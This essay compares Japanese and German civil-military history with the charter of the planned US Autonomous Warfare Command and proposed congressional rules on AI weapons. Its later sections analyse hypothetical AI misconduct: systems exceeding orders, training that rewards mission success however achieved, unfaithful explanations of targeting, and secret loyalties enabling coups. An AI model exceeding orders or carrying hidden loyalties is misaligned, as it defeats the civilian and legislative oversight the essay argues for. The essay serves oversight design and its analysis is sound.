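The South Sudan affair gave neither side much support. In July 2016 heavy fighting broke out in Juba, where Japanese army engineers were serving with the United Nations. Their daily logs used the word "combat", which was awkward because Japan's peacekeeping law assumed a ceasefire. When a journalist asked for the logs, the ministry answered that the army had thrown them away. Copies later turned up at the joint staff and then in the army. In July 2017 Defence Minister Inada Tomomi, the army's chief of staff and the ministry's top civil servant all resigned. Civil servants had helped conceal the army's copies, so giving them more authority would not necessarily have revealed the truth sooner. How much Inada knew remains disputed.

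In 2018 the ministry disclosed that the army had also found logs from its earlier mission in Iraq and had waited about a year to tell the minister. The engineers in Juba had obeyed their orders, but a minister cannot control an army if its staff decides which reports she sees. The Diet also cannot judge a mission if it believes the records no longer exist.

Japan's latest reform concerns the old division between the services. On 24 March 2025 it opened a Joint Operations Command in Tokyo with about 240 staff, under General Nagumo Kenichirō of the air force. The command directs land, sea and air operations for the defence minister, while the chief of the joint staff remains the minister's main military adviser. One officer did both jobs during the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and struggled to keep up. Japan now has one operational commander, whom a civilian can dismiss, in place of the two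 imperial general staffs.

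## What the two cases suggest for chartering AI-run forces

The United States is drawing up the charter of a command for drones and other unmanned weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and wants it in place by 1 October 2027. He promised it "service-like authorities". The American army, navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, which combatant commands then use in operations, and the new command would do some of both.

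This is a human-led command for unmanned systems under a civilian secretary, and nothing announced so far would make it independent in the way Japan's general staffs were. It is also not an AI-run force, meaning a military organization in which AI systems do much of the planning, direction or fighting. But AI will probably do more of its work over time, and its planners have to settle who funds it, who is responsible for its weapons and who can stop them. The comparisons with Germany and Japan here are inferences from their history, not arguments by the command's planners or critics.

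### Building a command before the law

Two men lead the preparations, known as Project Agincourt. Owen West is a Marine veteran and former energy trader who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026) obtained the one-page memo they issued on 30 November and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and give President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

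Creating a new combatant command requires a law. If Congress does not pass one, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This recalls Prussia in 1860, when William I and Roon created regiments before the deputies had accepted the army reform. But William claimed he could keep spending without a lawful budget, whereas Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has, and Congress can refuse him the money. The practical effect could still be similar, because the command would be awkward to dismantle by the time Congress votes. It may already have a headquarters, a nominated commander and its own career paths. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, add that each service will set up a component command too.

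The command's funding is less certain than its timetable. The start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that may not pass (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). Senate appropriators want to pay for drones and other priorities through steady annual funding, and argue in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time payments alone will not achieve progress. Annual funding would also let legislators reconsider more often than the Reichstag could with its five-year army votes.

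### What Congress has proposed

The main vehicle for new rules is the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. None of its AI provisions is in force yet. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. By mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The committee vote was 18 to 9, and the bill usually attracts fewer opponents, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The memo of 30 November still allowed that Congress might not act.

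Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's main requirements:

- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
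- Systems must keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The first requirement already exists in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but an administration can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. German civilians were in a similar position after Zabern, when the emperor improved the rules on using troops by an order he could withdraw.

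The same Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. It also provides for a robotics command. The Arms Control Association says the bill mandates the command, but the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its own bill as "permitting the establishment" of one.

The House focused on AI that helps people plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* quotes the House text, which would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, including software for war planning and choosing targets. In the same magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change."

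### The charter decisions

| Decision | Current or proposed American answer | Problem if AI does more of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Size and budget | Congress votes the money and the number of troops | A limit on troops does not limit drones or software |
| Orders | A human commander is responsible | One approval may cover thousands of choices by machines |
| General staff | Commanders and project heads answer to the secretary | Planning software shapes what the secretary hears |
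| Service ministers | A civilian secretary; the Senate confirms commanders | A sole supplier could withhold its model |
| Conduct towards civilians | Human responsibility and a record of incidents | A court cannot try a machine |
| War plans | The House would regulate planning tools | Civilians may be unable to check a forecast |
| Action abroad | Operators must be able to stop a system | The enemy may cut the link to the operators |
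| Mutiny | Military law punishes people | A few people might control most of the machines |
| Last word | The president, within laws that Congress passes | Congress may give its consent by saying nothing |

The committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), sets "end strengths", the number of people each service may have. William I and the parliamentary deputies fought over this number, but it would do little to limit a force made up mostly of machines. A legislature that wanted the same control would have to vote on the number of armed drones or the computing power available to direct them.

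The new command would also weaken an old check on the size of a force. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations". In imperial Germany the two were separate, so a war minister could ask the Reichstag for fewer men than the General Staff wanted. Combining them should make it faster to buy drones that suit the front, and it avoids the rivalries that Wilhelm II could never settle. But the officers who want more drones would also help decide how many to buy. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer quoted by Common Dreams, expects the Senate's proposed command to "face the same institutional incentives to expand its mission" as existing commands.

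The question of service ministers carries over least well. Hegseth does not need the military's permission to hold office, and the president can choose another commander if one refuses to serve. The nearest equivalent to the Japanese army's veto would be the leverage of a company whose model the force could not do without. The Senate bill has sections on competition in buying AI and on including alternative models in the Pentagon's generative AI platform. These sections may have commercial aims, but having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to pressure the army.

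### Who answers for a machine's choice

A Prussian command order had no minister's signature, so the Reichstag had nobody to question about it. An autonomous weapon poses a slightly different problem, because an officer may sign the order to use it without knowing what it will attack. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), warns of civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Senator Mark Kelly's provision on ultimate human responsibility is meant to prevent this.

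The hard part is deciding what the responsible person must do. Much of the committee's text follows a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill defines two levels of human judgment for weapons, one where a malfunction poses little or no risk to human life or safety and one where the risk is moderate or high. These levels measure the weapon's danger but do not specify whether a person must approve each target or only the area and time of an attack. An officer could satisfy such a rule by approving a mission he barely understands, and would be a poor witness if it went wrong.

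The requirement to keep records of a system's targeting logic is therefore one of the more useful proposals. In 1931 the Kwantung Army's chief legal officer signed a false report on the Mukden explosion, and Tokyo had no good way to check it. With a machine, investigators could compare its records with its sensor data and run the same software again. This works only if somebody outside the unit holds the records, as Japan's defence ministry showed when it denied having the logs from South Sudan. The records also have to reflect how the system actually chose its target, which is difficult with today's AI models because a plausible explanation may not be the true one.

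According to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), the proposed command would have special authority to test and evaluate weapons, so it would help judge equipment that it had chosen and wanted to use. The Japanese commanders who headed the courts for their own officers had a much worse conflict of interest, but the remedy in both cases is an outside judge. The Senate text assigns that role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two-thirds.

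### Planning software as a general staff

Moltke told Wilhelm II in 1914 that the army could not turn east, and nobody else in the room could check his claim. An AI planning tool could put a president in the same position. If it ranks three options and omits a fourth, the president may choose freely among the three and never learn about the fourth. This is the best reason for the House's proposal, which covers advice as well as weapons.

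The Senate's nuclear rule shows the limits of regulating only the final decision. It would require a human to decide on a launch, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets. A president with minutes to decide might do little more than approve a plan that software had prepared.

AI could also make civilian control easier. The German General Staff dropped its eastern plan in 1913, partly because keeping a second deployment plan up to date took a lot of work. Software might update a dozen plans every night and show how long each would leave for diplomacy. The German chancellor had no staff who could check the army's plans this way, but a civilian secretary could have his own staff run the same tool, or a competing one, and ask why the answers differ.

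An oversight body needs people and time to do this. LawAI, a legal research institute, examined an AI steering committee that Congress created for the Pentagon in a defence authorization act. The law gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and it might meet only three or four times before its report was due. LawAI worries that the committee's senior members will delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who might satisfy Congress's formal requirements but put off the difficult disagreements. Japan's mid-ranking officers put off theirs in 1941 by writing incompatible policies into one document for their superiors to approve.

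### Acting beyond orders

Writers at the US National Defense University have used the phrase "insubordination by algorithm", which brings to mind a machine that defies its commander. A machine could also cause trouble by pursuing its task too far. Suppose testers tell a system it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected it to real weapons. It could fire on real people while following its instructions exactly.

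Such a system would be closer to the army in Hull's account of South-West Africa, where she blames the army's habit of completing its task at any cost more than any wish to defy Berlin. It would not be like Itagaki and Ishiwara, who wanted a different policy from their government's and prepared it in secret. A commander's order could also describe the situation as wrongly as the testers did in this example. A charter should therefore forbid a system to disobey and also require it to stop and ask when the facts no longer match its orders.

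Asking for instructions is hard when the enemy jams communications, which is also when autonomous weapons are most useful. Anderson found that officers seized territory without authorization far more often where there was no telegraph. A drone has no ambitions, but it would still have to act on old instructions in a situation its commander cannot see. Limits on time and area would help. The Coons-Reed bill would require a weapon to finish its attack within a period and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to break off or seek further instructions.

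Under an exemption in the same bill, the secretary may use a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if he finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notifies the defence committees and hears no objection from any of them within 30 days. The standard is sensible, because constant supervision would be a poor reason to prefer a weapon that kills more bystanders. But the exemption treats the committees' silence as consent. Japanese officers benefited from an emperor who seldom objected, and a secretary could benefit in the same way from a committee too busy to object. Requiring a vote would be slower, but it would make members take responsibility for the decision.

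### Many agents, one responsibility

AI-run forces would probably use many models working together, which could make it unclear which one is responsible for a decision. One model might pick targets, another plan the attack and a third check the plan. If each left a doubtful target for the others to examine, the attack could go ahead without any of them having checked the target properly.

Japan's leaders passed a decision around in this way in October 1941, when Oikawa left the choice between war and diplomacy to Konoe, and Tōjō said that the general staffs had to agree as well. The causes may differ, though, because Oikawa was protecting the navy's share of money and steel, and the models would have no such interest. They might still leave gaps if nobody had made one of them responsible for the whole plan, so removing ambition and service rivalry may not be enough to prevent them.

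After the Second World War, Germany and Japan each gave command to a named minister. A charter for an AI-run force could apply the same idea at a lower level by assigning one model to check each operation as a whole. That model would need a human superior with the power to stop the operation, or responsibility would rest with another machine.

### Punishing a machine

The executions of 1936 probably did much to end the mutinies in Tokyo. Such punishment would not work on a machine, which has no career to lose and no officer caste to shelter it. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, and they can correct every copy at once, which no army could do with its officers. But identical copies also share their faults. During that year's revolt, a guard commander ordered a rebel lieutenant out of the palace grounds because he judged the situation differently. In a force made up of copies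 of one model, there might be none that would act differently from the rest.

Punishment and reward should be aimed at the people who build and command the machines, because they still have careers. The danger is that when a system exceeds its orders and wins, its commander might get a promotion and its maker a larger contract. Training could make this worse if developers rewarded models for completing missions without checking how they did it. Japan's government of 1931 taught ambitious officers much the same lesson by accepting the conquest of Manchuria. The Senate's proposed incident repository would cover unintended behaviour as well as failures, so it could record victories won by exceeding orders, provided that officers report them.

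### A force that obeys too well

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, raises the opposite worry. It argues that people who try to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. Leaders might make military AI systems openly loyal to themselves, or developers might build in secret loyalties. A small group might also gain exclusive access to the most capable AI.

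AI-run forces could let a leader take or hold power without the cooperation of many people. A general strike did much to defeat the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920, but workers could not have stopped a government that relied on machines instead of their labor. Japan's rebels of 1936 needed nearly 1,500 men and had to deceive most of them. Hitler's takeover of command in 1938 is a better guide to this danger than the independence of supreme command, because it gave the army a civilian master whom nobody could restrain. The main failure of independent command was that elected leaders could not control soldiers.

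Forethought proposes that AI systems refuse to help with coups and that independent auditors check them for secret loyalties. It also proposes that armed forces buy from several suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to seize power. A single headquarters for most of a country's autonomous weapons would need careful design to meet that last standard. Component commands in each service may help a little, but not if one official could direct them all.

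Dividing control has drawbacks, as it did under Wilhelm II, who had dozens of separate advisers. A charter could limit them by requiring several authorities to approve the most dangerous uses of force, but letting any one of them halt an operation. Under a version of this rule in Germany's Basic Law, either chamber of parliament can end the army's use against insurgents at home. Giving many people the power to halt operations would be risky in war, since an enemy might find one of them, so the rule probably suits domestic use better.

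Rules for refusing orders are harder to design. A machine that never refuses is ideal for a coup, while one that acts on its own view of the national interest would be repeating the reasoning of the young officers. The German Soldiers Act draws a workable distinction by requiring soldiers to refuse criminal orders without allowing them to launch operations of their own. An AI system could have the same narrow duty to refuse and report. But it would have to recognize a criminal order from whatever its superiors chose to tell it, and people planning a coup would have a strong reason to disguise their orders.
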